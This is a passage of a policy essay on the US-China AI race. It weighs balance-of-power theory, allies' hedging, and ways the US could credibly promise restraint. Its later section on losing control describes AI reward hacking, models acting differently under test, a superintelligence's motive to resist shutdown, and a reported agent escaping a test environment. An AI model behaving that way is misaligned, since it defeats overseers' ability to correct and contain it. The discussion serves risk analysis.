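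A state can hold talks with a rival while balancing against it, as both superpowers did for much of the Cold War. But a government convinced that its rival was months from being able to disarm it would be unlikely to settle for a safety channel and a promise of unspecified countermeasures. China is behaving more like a country that fears being shut out of an important technology and expects to have years to respond.

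### Allies and middle powers

Many other governments now fund "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own control. In February 2025 the European Union announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. In 2024 India approved a programme of about $1.25 billion. South Korea is funding domestic companies to build a national model, and in October 2025 it arranged to obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips.

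The Korean purchase shows why few of these programmes count as balancing. A country that runs its own model on American chips depends less on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it still needs Washington's permission to buy the next generation of chips. None of these governments is trying to offset American power in AI as a whole. They mainly want more freedom of action, so Layne's term "leash-slipping" fits their programmes better.

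Other states are hedging, which means staying on good terms with the stronger state while preparing in case it becomes unreliable. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The United Arab Emirates has since agreed to host one of the world's largest American-backed data centres, and also publishes its own models. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes middle powers as hoping that AI will create a world with several centres of power but at risk of getting caught between the United States and China.

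Japan and the Netherlands have followed the United States on export controls, but Triolo describes them as unwilling participants that still resist some of the details. The November 2026 rule could test relations with a wider group, because it restricts companies in five countries for fear of what China might do with their chips. It is too early to know how those countries will respond.

In January 2026, many commentators thought that friendly states had begun to balance against the United States. Walt wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026) that the world's reaction to Trump's threats should surprise nobody. He had refined Waltz's theory in the 1980s by arguing that states balance against threats, not power alone. A strong state that seems friendly attracts allies, which would explain why the United States still had about 70 long after the Soviet collapse.

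Andreas Kluth applied this idea in a column that the Taipei Times published the same month. He quoted Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who had said at Davos that middle powers must act together "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu." Canada had just formed a strategic partnership with China, India was improving its relations with Beijing, and the European Union had sped up a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur after decades of delay.

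Walt told Kluth he wasn't surprised that allies had first spent a year flattering Trump. Opposing the United States hurts a country's interests, and so many countries had been injured that each could hope others would go first. He still did not expect America's NATO allies to join forces with China.

Kluth's examples have little to do with AI. Carney was responding to Trump's threats to annex Canada and Greenland and his tariffs on most American trading partners. Saudi Arabia's defence pact with Pakistan followed an Israeli air strike on Qatar. States also sign trade agreements for ordinary economic gains, so these agreements would be weak evidence of balancing even if AI had been the cause.

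The timing suggests that American allies reacted to how the United States treated them, as Walt's theory predicts, rather than to its strength in AI. From late 2022 to the end of 2024, the United States was already well ahead in AI and was using its control of chips against China, yet its allies mostly joined the controls or tried to buy more American technology. Their attitude changed in 2025 and early 2026, when they faced new American tariffs and threats, although the American lead in models was, if anything, narrower by then.

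The two causes may become harder to separate. A government that has faced threats over Greenland or its exports has reason to ask whether Washington would also cut off its access to AI, and developing sovereign AI is one way to prepare. The allies' calm before 2025 is limited evidence of how they will react in the future, because the American lead was then a matter of months and they largely trusted the president.

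## Can the leading state credibly promise restraint?

A leading state that wants to avoid sabotage or war could try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear from its success. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examine whether and how the United States could do this, assuming it keeps building powerful AI. It would have to persuade rivals in advance that it would leave them alone even if it became able to overpower them.

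Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean exploiting a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" to mean a policy of not doing so. A restrained state could still outgrow its rivals and keep its military superiority. Lonergan and Jensen's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "restraint" for a much broader strategy of doing less abroad.

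Patell and Guest argue that restraint serves the United States' own interests. A war with China would seriously harm the United States even if it won, so preventing one may be worth more than keeping the option to overpower China. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

### Why rivals would doubt the promise

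One obstacle, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the promise has to bind a government far more powerful than the one that makes it. Today's United States needs trading partners, allies and a reputation for keeping its word, but a state with a decisive advantage might need none of them. A fixed penalty also matters less as the leader's economy grows. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3% of American annual output today, but would be about 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

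The other obstacle is the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" consists of preferences that others cannot see, which here means how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage. Most signalling models keep the type fixed, but it changes when new people take office, and the same people may want more once dominance is within reach. In January 2026, Amodei similarly questioned whether existing political and social systems were mature enough to wield "almost unimaginable power".

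Libya shows how a sincere promise can lose its value. It gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011, after an uprising in Libya, the United States, now under a different president, joined the air campaign that helped overthrow the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

Stated intentions can also be hard to read within a single administration. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump rejected calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety within days of agreeing to the AI safety channel with Xi. The two positions are compatible, since a president can want a channel only for emergencies. But a Chinese official would struggle to predict American policy a year ahead, let alone after a breakthrough.

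### Four ways to pay for credibility

A promise that costs nothing to make or break is "cheap talk", and rivals learn little from it. Patell and Guest therefore consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes the amount. A public pledge ties a leader's hands if voters or foreign governments would punish a breach. Mobilising troops is a sunk cost, and maintaining a base abroad is an installment cost. A reducible cost works like a deposit that the state gets back for good behaviour.

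Suppose an aggressive leader values exploiting a decisive advantage at 10 and holding back at 0 before any costs. The table gives this leader's payoff from each choice.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Cost of 2: exploit / hold back | Cost of 12: exploit / hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | 8 / 0 | −2 / 0 |
| Sunk cost | Now, with no refund | 8 / −2 | −2 / −12 |
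| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | 8 / −2 | −2 / −12 |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | 8 / 0 | −2 / 0 |

When the cost is 2, the aggressive leader exploits its advantage in every case. When the cost is 12, it holds back if it has tied its hands or paid a deposit. Sunk and installment costs of any size don't affect its choice, because the leader bears them whatever it does, and the payoff from exploiting is always 10 higher than the payoff from holding back.

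Sunk costs could still signal restraint if only restrained leaders were willing to bear them, but an aggressive leader may be willing to bear more. Suppose a preventive war would leave each side 5 units worse off, and the rival will attack unless it sees the signal. A restrained leader would give up as much as 5 units to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 15, because it would avoid the war and also gain 10 from exploiting its advantage later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too.

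Installment costs have the same weakness, but they have one practical use that the model leaves out. If the leader stopped paying them, its rivals would be warned, though this would help only if they could still respond.

Anthropic's recent delay is mostly a sunk cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The same passage, reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for one company when the lead is that short, but the time is lost however the United States behaves later.

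Beijing might not find the delay reassuring, and Amodei did not offer it as reassurance. The delay was meant partly to protect the model's weights better, which would make the American lead harder to steal. Anthropic also does not speak for the US government, though this may matter less abroad than at home. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

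A national pause would be a stronger signal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating a joint slowdown. A long pause would let China catch up and leave the United States with less of an advantage to exploit, which wasting money for show would not do. But Lifland would resume development if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, so the pause might be too short to erase most of the lead.

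### What the formal models add

Patell and Guest model these arguments in their appendices as a game with three moves. The leader, which knows its own type, chooses a signal. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

The leader can tie its hands by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise of restraint. Peace then holds if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 10 here. Restrained and aggressive leaders make the same promise, and both keep it. The rival never learns which kind of leader it faces, but it doesn't need to. It should therefore focus more on the size of the penalty than on whether the leader seems sincere.

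A promise reveals the leader's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive leader is so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. With the numbers above, that requires a penalty of at least 15 and a loss of at least 5 from leaving the advantage unused. The aggressive leader then refuses to make the promise, which reveals its type, and the rival attacks.

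A deposit gives the leader more reason to keep its word than most public pledges do. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments can punish a breach only if the leader still needs something from them. A deposit avoids both problems, but if the rival attacks anyway, a leader that has deposited 10 loses that in addition to the 5 it loses from the war.

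Patell and Guest also calculate how much type shift a rival can tolerate. If a restrained leader has probability *p* of turning aggressive, and the rival would lose *c* in a war and *V* if trampled, the rival stays at peace only when *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. A rival that would lose 5 in a war and 20 if trampled tolerates a 25% chance that the leader turns aggressive. If it would lose 50 when trampled, it tolerates only 10%. These figures assume that war would certainly stop the leader. If war had only a 50% chance of stopping the leader, the limits would double to 50% and 20%.

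The calculation also assumes that a leader who turned aggressive would break the promise. But in the paper's own model of tying hands, a penalty of 12 stops anyone who values dominance at 10, including a leader who only recently became aggressive. A change of leader matters only if the new one values dominance at more than the penalty. Nobody can set an upper limit on how much a future president would value it, so the type shift problem remains, but a larger penalty helps with both that and the power shift problem.

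### Tying a president's hands at home

Elections, courts and allies might restrain the leading state whatever it promises. Patell and Guest look for changes that would make the promise itself harder to break, beginning with the president's power to start a war. American presidents have used force without asking Congress by arguing that an operation was too limited to count as a war, as they did over Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, would give Congress a chance to object and make it politically harder to go ahead.

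The National Security Reforms and Accountability Act, a 2023 bill that did not pass, would have gone further by giving Congress more authority over the decision to go to war. The wording of any such law would also matter. The War Powers Consultation Act, an unsuccessful 2014 bill, covered combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. A law with that wording might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could end within hours and involve no soldiers.

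Covert action leaves a larger gap in congressional oversight. Presidents must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert operation before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances they can tell only eight senior members of Congress, and they can renew that limit after 180 days. They can also skip advance notice if they inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline and requiring presidents to tell more committees. They would also bar the Pentagon from placing weapons derived from AI in its most secretive category of programme.

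Chinese officials could read such laws, but they would have trouble checking whether a president was secretly violating them, and a later Congress could repeal them. Appointments of officials with a record of caution are even easier to reverse, and nobody knows how those officials would behave with far more power. Regular diplomacy can give rivals more current information about American aims, but a government planning to exploit its advantage would be just as willing to talk.

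### Taking the option away

A more ambitious approach is to make trampling impossible, or nearly so. Patell and Guest call such measures "foreclosure guarantees." The United States might build AI systems that cannot design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or systems that can do these things but refuse to, even for their operators.

A rival would have to verify that the systems it can see have the promised limits and that no other powerful systems exist. American developers would not want to show rivals how their best models work, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. Inspectors would therefore have to check that nobody had altered the model since their last visit.

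Finding secret AI systems would require tracking AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the scale of AI training. Because the parties do not trust one another, governments would verify compliance by tracking chips. This could help expose a hidden training project, but it would not show what an existing model would do if a president ordered it to attack.

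#### Model specifications and hardware

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer intends its AI to behave. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents, since the United States has already pledged it in the UN Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers could delete such a clause, but requiring them to follow a public procedure would give rivals some warning.

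Washington has lately resisted limits on its use of AI, as Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic showed. A sovereignty clause would be another such limit, so the US government would probably ask for a version without it, even though it is the government that most needs to bind itself.

Outside inspectors could check the ordinary version of a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic commits to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei compares this to bank supervisors working inside the banks. The evaluators check safety practices, and they could presumably also confirm that a sovereignty clause was still in force. But Beijing would have to trust them, and they might never see a classified military version.

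Limits built into AI chips would be harder to reverse than a written promise. Researchers have proposed mechanisms that would prevent a chip from running AI with certain capabilities, though the technology may take several years to develop. A rival would have to inspect the chips and make sure that the United States was not producing others without the limits. Whoever controlled the factories could also leave the limits out of the next generation of chips.

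None of these limits would stop ordinary research from having military uses. A model that refused to design weapons could still discover a new material or a better sensor that human engineers could use in weapons. The model might also help build a successor without these limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation to refuse to help build any successor that lacks the guarantee. They warn that this would make AI systems harder to correct, and that somebody could use the same method to lock in bad principles.

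#### Escrow

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose the deposit if it broke a promise of restraint toward a rival. Patell and Guest think AI chips are a promising choice. American companies could keep using chips in a foreign data centre remotely, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

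If the United States placed AI chips in another country as a deposit against breaking its promise, rivals could verify this more easily than a model's behaviour, because inspectors can count chips. But losing a few data centres might matter little to a country whose AI was multiplying its wealth, and a deposit large enough to matter would be hard to get through Congress. The United States might also retake the chips by force, although it would have to reach them before the host destroyed them. The host would also need to resist American pressure, which the Netherlands and Taiwan have found difficult.

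#### Defensive weapons

Patell and Guest borrow the idea of "active shields" from Eric Drexler's 1980s writing on nanotechnology. These are the leading state's own weapons, with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. Some might fire only after an enemy had struck, and others might have geographical limits, such as a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, but these prevent unauthorised use by individuals and do not bind the government.

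A weapon's sensors can detect its location more easily than whether its owner has been attacked. Both sides would also have reasons to fool a sensor meant to detect an attack, the owner to unlock its weapons and the rival to keep them locked. But a nuclear missile that could not enter enemy airspace could not retaliate, so the United States would be unlikely to accept a location limit on its whole arsenal. Rivals would have to check that most American weapons had the limits, that engineers had not removed them, and that no replacements were in production.

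Even purely defensive weapons could alarm a rival, since a missile shield makes a first strike safer for its owner. Giving the rival the same shield would remove this particular danger, but the rival would have to believe the offer. At their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan that he could not take seriously his promise to share planned missile defences, because the United States was unwilling to share even dairy equipment.

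#### Automatic penalties

Automatic degradation would destroy or lock important American assets if monitors detected a first strike. Patell and Guest's example is a switch that cuts power to military data centres. A rival would need to inspect the switch and be sure that the United States had no spare data centres outside the system. The United States would need to be just as sure that nobody could trigger the switch with false evidence. American engineers could build a way around the switch, and a president might order them to disconnect it.

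They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This automatic penalty applied only to Iran, the weaker party, and the United States faced none when President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. The withdrawal is also a fair example of type shift, since Trump abandoned a commitment his predecessor had made three years earlier.

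### When rivals are unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very hard to prove its restraint to a rival who was confident that it would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They think proving restraint becomes much more practical when the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that an American government would use it to trample others. The promise also need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

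A promise of restraint can prevent a war even if the rival does not fully believe it, because the rival's risk is the product of three probabilities. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States will gain one if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then trample others. The overall chance of being trampled is about 29%, slightly above the 25% that the rival tolerates in the earlier example. If American measures lower the last probability from 60% to 50%, the overall chance falls to 24.5% and the rival holds back.

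However, the promise may stop working as a breakthrough approaches. If the rival raises the first two figures to 95% each, even a 30% chance of American aggression leaves a 27% chance of being trampled. Reassurance works best while the technology still seems doubtful, but many rivals would not attack at that stage anyway. It matters most for a government that is worried about a breakthrough but not yet convinced that one is coming.

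Some measures could also add to the worry. Patell and Guest admit that new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming. If the measures that lowered the 60% to 50% also raised the two technical estimates from 70% to 80%, the chance of being trampled would rise to 32%. Washington would do better to adopt general limits early, before they could be taken as a sign that it has discovered something.

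Patell and Guest are right that the leading state does not have to prove its restraint beyond doubt. Their case is good for now, while the American lead is short and most governments are unsure what AI will make possible. It is much weaker if the sudden breakthrough that Aschenbrenner expects occurs.

### A self-imposed check and an outside one

Waltz would probably not have accepted a promise, a statute or a model specification in place of an outside check, because the leading state could undo any of them on its own. The history of missile defence supports him. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves largely open to each other's missiles. The United States kept to the treaty while it faced the Soviet Union, and withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker and could do little about it.

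Washington's current approach to AI companies shows how weak a check can be when no outsider enforces it. In September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord covers companies, not the government's conduct abroad, but a foreign rival would be right to ask who would hold the government to a promise of restraint.

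Chips held in another country would give the host real power over the United States, which it could use without American permission. A Waltzian could accept such an arrangement if the deposit was large enough that losing it would hurt the United States, and if the host was strong enough to keep it. A Waltzian could also accept limits that rivals could inspect and that the leader could not quickly remove. But a state bound this tightly would arguably no longer have a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest themselves ask whether a country would still have one if it used hardware limits to avoid turning powerful AI into weapons. The most credible forms of restraint come close to restoring the balance of power that Waltz wanted.

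Waltz still had reasons to welcome weaker measures, as his example of Prussia's moderation towards Austria suggests. Laws and public pledges might calm rivals for a few years while they made their nuclear forces safer or caught up in AI. A Waltzian should treat these measures as a way to gain that time, but object if the leading state offered them as a reason for rivals to stop building up their own strength.

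### Amodei's offer to share the benefits

The 2024 entente strategy tries to reassure other countries in a different way, by offering to share AI's benefits with those that help the coalition promote democracy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes Amodei comparing the idea to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States began helping other countries with civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

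Sharing could make a rival less willing to fight by giving it more to lose. In the earlier example, a rival that lost 5 from war and 20 from being trampled tolerated a 25% chance of being trampled. If it also expected benefits worth 5 from a peaceful leader, it would tolerate a 40% chance. But the leader would still gain as much from breaking its promise. If sharing left it worse off, it would gain slightly more, because it could stop sharing once it was dominant.

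Amodei's terms also direct the benefits away from China, the state that most needs reassurance. Its government could join only by supporting a strategy meant to weaken its own form of rule, and the coalition would aim to isolate states that refused. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, takes a similar position on chips, arguing that the United States should export its computing power, "just not to China". Sharing the benefits this way might win over India or Brazil, but it would not make China feel more secure, and the growing coalition might make it feel less so.

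By late 2026 Amodei was offering China more. His plan for pacing AI development includes coordination with Beijing on safety, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline to report AI incidents. Working together to prevent accidents would benefit China without requiring it to become a democracy. But Amodei would keep the export controls, and he still writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

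The history of nuclear sharing suggests another difficulty, which is that a state may stop supplying technology it has promised to share. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada and the United States had helped it build for peaceful purposes. Congress tightened the law on nuclear exports in 1978, and France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s. The Americans had good reason to change their minds, but India still lost its American supply before the agreement ended.

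Access to an AI model in an American data centre would be easier to cut off than reactor fuel, so a country that came to rely on the model would give Washington more power over itself. Sharing medicines and scientific discoveries would be safer for the recipient, because nobody can take back a published cure, but it would not help China resist coercion. Advanced chips in China would help it do so, but they would also help it catch up, which is why Amodei wants to keep them out.

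## Would a balance of AI power be safer than one state's superiority?

Waltz's warning about unbalanced power applies to any state that holds it, including China. If the United States held back and China gained a decisive advantage, other states would face the danger he described, from a government its citizens cannot vote out. A realist who objects to American superiority must object equally to Chinese superiority. This is probably the best answer supporters of a wide American lead can give, because it starts from the realist's own premise.

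Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race carries a "triple risk" of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. They put being overtaken first because at most one country can win, and nothing guarantees it will be the United States. Anthropic points to its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

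This reasoning gives the United States a good case for preventing China from gaining unchallengeable superiority, but it justifies seeking such superiority for itself only if no stable position exists between the two outcomes. Many supporters of a wide lead believe that none does. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". If small leads grow by themselves, two countries can stay roughly level only if the one in front keeps choosing not to pull away. Chinese labs have so far stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips, which suggests that this compounding is either weak or only beginning.

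### Can chip controls deny superiority without seeking it?

A ban on chip sales slows Chinese AI by the same amount whether Washington wants to dominate or only to avoid being dominated, so Chinese officials have to infer its purpose from its other actions. A policy meant only to deny China superiority would stop once China could not pull ahead. Anthropic's proposal goes further, since it aims both to avoid authoritarian leadership in AI and to gain a lead of 12 to 24 months that keeps growing.

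Export controls also cannot hold a gap steady by themselves. Suppose the United States starts with eleven times China's computing power, the figure Anthropic cites for tighter controls. If each year American computing power doubles and China's grows by half, the ratio reaches almost 20 after two years and 26 after three. To prevent Chinese superiority without gaining superiority itself, the United States would have to accept some limit of its own.

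Amodei proposed something close to this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged AI companies to develop their models more slowly. He also wanted the US government to keep advanced chips and chip-making tools out of China, catch smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from reaching such chips through data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" as fearmongering.

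Their reaction is understandable, because the chip ban would bind China at once, while American companies could end a voluntary slowdown whenever they liked. President Trump's language makes it even harder to see the ban as purely defensive. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will go on leading China and everyone else. To make its controls look like denial, a government would have to stop talking about dominance, say how large a lead it considered enough, and offer to relax the controls in return for limits that both countries accepted.

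A state can also prevent a rival from dominating it by making itself less vulnerable. After Firefox's developers gained access to Mythos Preview, they fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Such repairs reduce the harm any foreign AI could do to American computers, and they don't weaken China. Quieter submarines and better-protected command networks also protect a state without weakening its rival, though missile shields do weaken the rival.

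### Offensive and defensive realists

Realists disagree about whether a state should stop at denying superiority to its rivals. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), which set out offensive realism, John Mearsheimer argued that a state can never be sure what others intend, or how much power it will need in ten or twenty years. He concluded that the safest course is to gain power whenever the benefits exceed the costs, and that a state is safest as the only great power. Mearsheimer thought no state could dominate the whole world, because armies cannot easily cross oceans against a strong defender. He made one exception, for a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation.

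A decisive advantage in AI could create that exception. A 2019 book chapter by Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI and global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite it among the works that consider whether the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world.

Defensive realists such as Waltz think states should seek only enough power to be secure, because a state that seeks more frightens others into opposing it. In a CSIS essay based on this view, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that the United States is already exceptionally safe, protected by its nuclear deterrent, and would only overextend itself by trying to preserve its supremacy. They also note a new interest in offensive realism in Washington.

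Defensive and offensive realists both accept that states live under anarchy and fear one another, and both would advise the United States to keep China from dominating. They disagree about whether power beyond a certain point still makes a state safer. On Fiammenghi's security curve, defensive realists expect a state that seeks dominance to get stuck where its growing strength provokes opposition, while offensive realists think it may reach the far end, where opposition is hopeless.

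Whether a balance of AI power would be safer depends on technical facts that neither school of realism can establish. Mearsheimer's advice looks better if a breakthrough comes quickly and favours attack, because waiting would then be dangerous. Waltz's advice looks better if nuclear forces can survive and rivals can catch up. Cyber weapons give some support to each view. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan, who argues that an attacker needs to find only one flaw while a defender has to fix them all. Ferguson accepts that the advantage may later return to defenders, and Firefox's repairs suggest that it could.

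Offensive realism is also awkward as advice for two nuclear powers, because if both follow it, they enter an expensive race that at most one can win.

### Dangers between near-equals

Supporters of American superiority can grant all this and still argue that a close race is worse. Anthropic believes that nearly equal rivals would cut back on safety testing because they fear each other. It adds that a strong second power may be careless. As of 2025, none of the 13 leading Chinese labs had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An outside assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about such weapons far less often than American models did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. A balance between two governments could therefore make dangerous tools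 available to people neither government can deter.

The danger from published models is real, but the claim about safety testing is less certain. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", which is roughly where they are now. Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks despite this competition. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies have an interest in looking responsible, but they did lose time.

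An American lab's nearest competitors are also mostly American. In a passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A two-year lead over China would not change the competitive pressure between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator can control. A national lead would give the companies more time for safety only if somebody made them use it that way. In March 2026, however, the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI.

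Miscalculation is a danger in any balance of power. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of war, which would give leaders less time to think in a crisis and might tempt some to let AI decide on nuclear launches. An AI system might handle most situations well and still miss something that a person would grasp at once. They cite Kenneth Payne, who argues that a machine built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Adversaries can also trick AI systems.

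These dangers can also arise when one state is ahead. Rendall and colleagues think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, so a growing American lead could make this problem worse. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba partly to narrow that gap. Crises continued after the Soviet Union caught up, but most historians consider them less dangerous.

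Another, older argument for superiority comes from the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who held in *World Politics* (1958) that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leading state. His argument concerns the moment of overtaking, so it gives more reason to fear a sudden change in who leads than to fear lasting equality. An AI race could bring several such changes within a few years.

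The main benefit of a balance of power is that states constrain each other, and the war with Iran shows both the value and the limits of this. The United States killed Iran's supreme leader and wrecked much of the country's armed forces, using AI to help select targets. What remained of the regime then closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drone strikes. When Ferguson wrote in June 2026, American forces could not reopen it without unacceptable losses. Even a badly beaten state could constrain the strongest one, but Iran's hold on the strait did not prevent the attack. A check that deters an attack is much more useful than one that works only afterwards, and China, with nuclear weapons and a far larger economy than Iran's, provides that deterrence.

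### Losing control of AI

A balance of power between states would not restrain an AI system that had escaped the control of all of them. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a superintelligence could become the single world authority, a role realists imagine for a dominant state. Waltz was writing about unbalanced power among states, not machines, but a superintelligence in that position would hold the most unbalanced power of all.

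Their concern is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train systems partly by rewarding behaviour they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers mostly cannot see why a system behaves as it does, and a wide range of goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. The most advanced systems can often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. Even without consciousness or hatred, a superintelligence would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would defeat almost any goal it had.

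Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues conclude that even someone who thinks the danger will probably never materialize would be foolish to ignore it.

A race raises the risk by leaving less time for safety research, diverting money and staff from it, and encouraging secrecy that keeps outsiders from noticing problems. It also makes the two countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

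A balance also requires more builders, so there are more chances for one to lose control of its AI. If two countries each build superintelligence and each has an independent 10% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is 19%. With five builders it is 41%. On this count, a single leader would be safer than two builders if its own risk were below 19%. It might keep its risk that low by using its lead to be careful, but a government that put speed first could easily exceed 19%. The builders' risks are also not fully independent. If one country solves the control problem and tells the others, all of them become safer.

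Rendall and colleagues argue that each government has a selfish reason to share what it learns about alignment, because none gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But some alignment research also makes AI more useful, so a government might hesitate to publish work that would improve its rival's products as well as their safety.

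In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, make a broader case aimed at governments that care only about their own interests. They argue that racing greatly increases catastrophic risks, that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers anyway, and that cooperation could bring most of the benefits at much less risk. Their doubt about domination also weakens one part of the triple risk. If winning would not bring domination, being overtaken by China would be a serious setback for the United States but would not end its independence.

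The central problem in both a close race between equals and a race for superiority is that each side goes as fast as it can. The more promising alternatives are meant to slow the competition or lower its stakes.

### Restraint, détente and pacing

Five proposals from 2026 differ mainly in how much they require of China. Lonergan and Jensen favour a grand strategy of restraint, in which the United States does less abroad and builds its economy. Ferguson wants détente through AI arms control. Amodei wants to pace AI development, starting within the United States. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Lifland would pause AI research and then negotiate a joint slowdown.

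| Proposal | What it needs from China | How anyone would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Continued trade in minerals and other inputs | No checks, since it involves no agreement |
| Détente | Joint rules to keep the most dangerous models from spreading | Ferguson describes no method |
| Amodei's pacing | Cooperation on safety, but no slowdown before American companies act | Independent evaluators inside American companies |
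| OpenAI's capability limits | The same limits for Chinese labs, or they could overtake | Common scores for models, with no inspector named |
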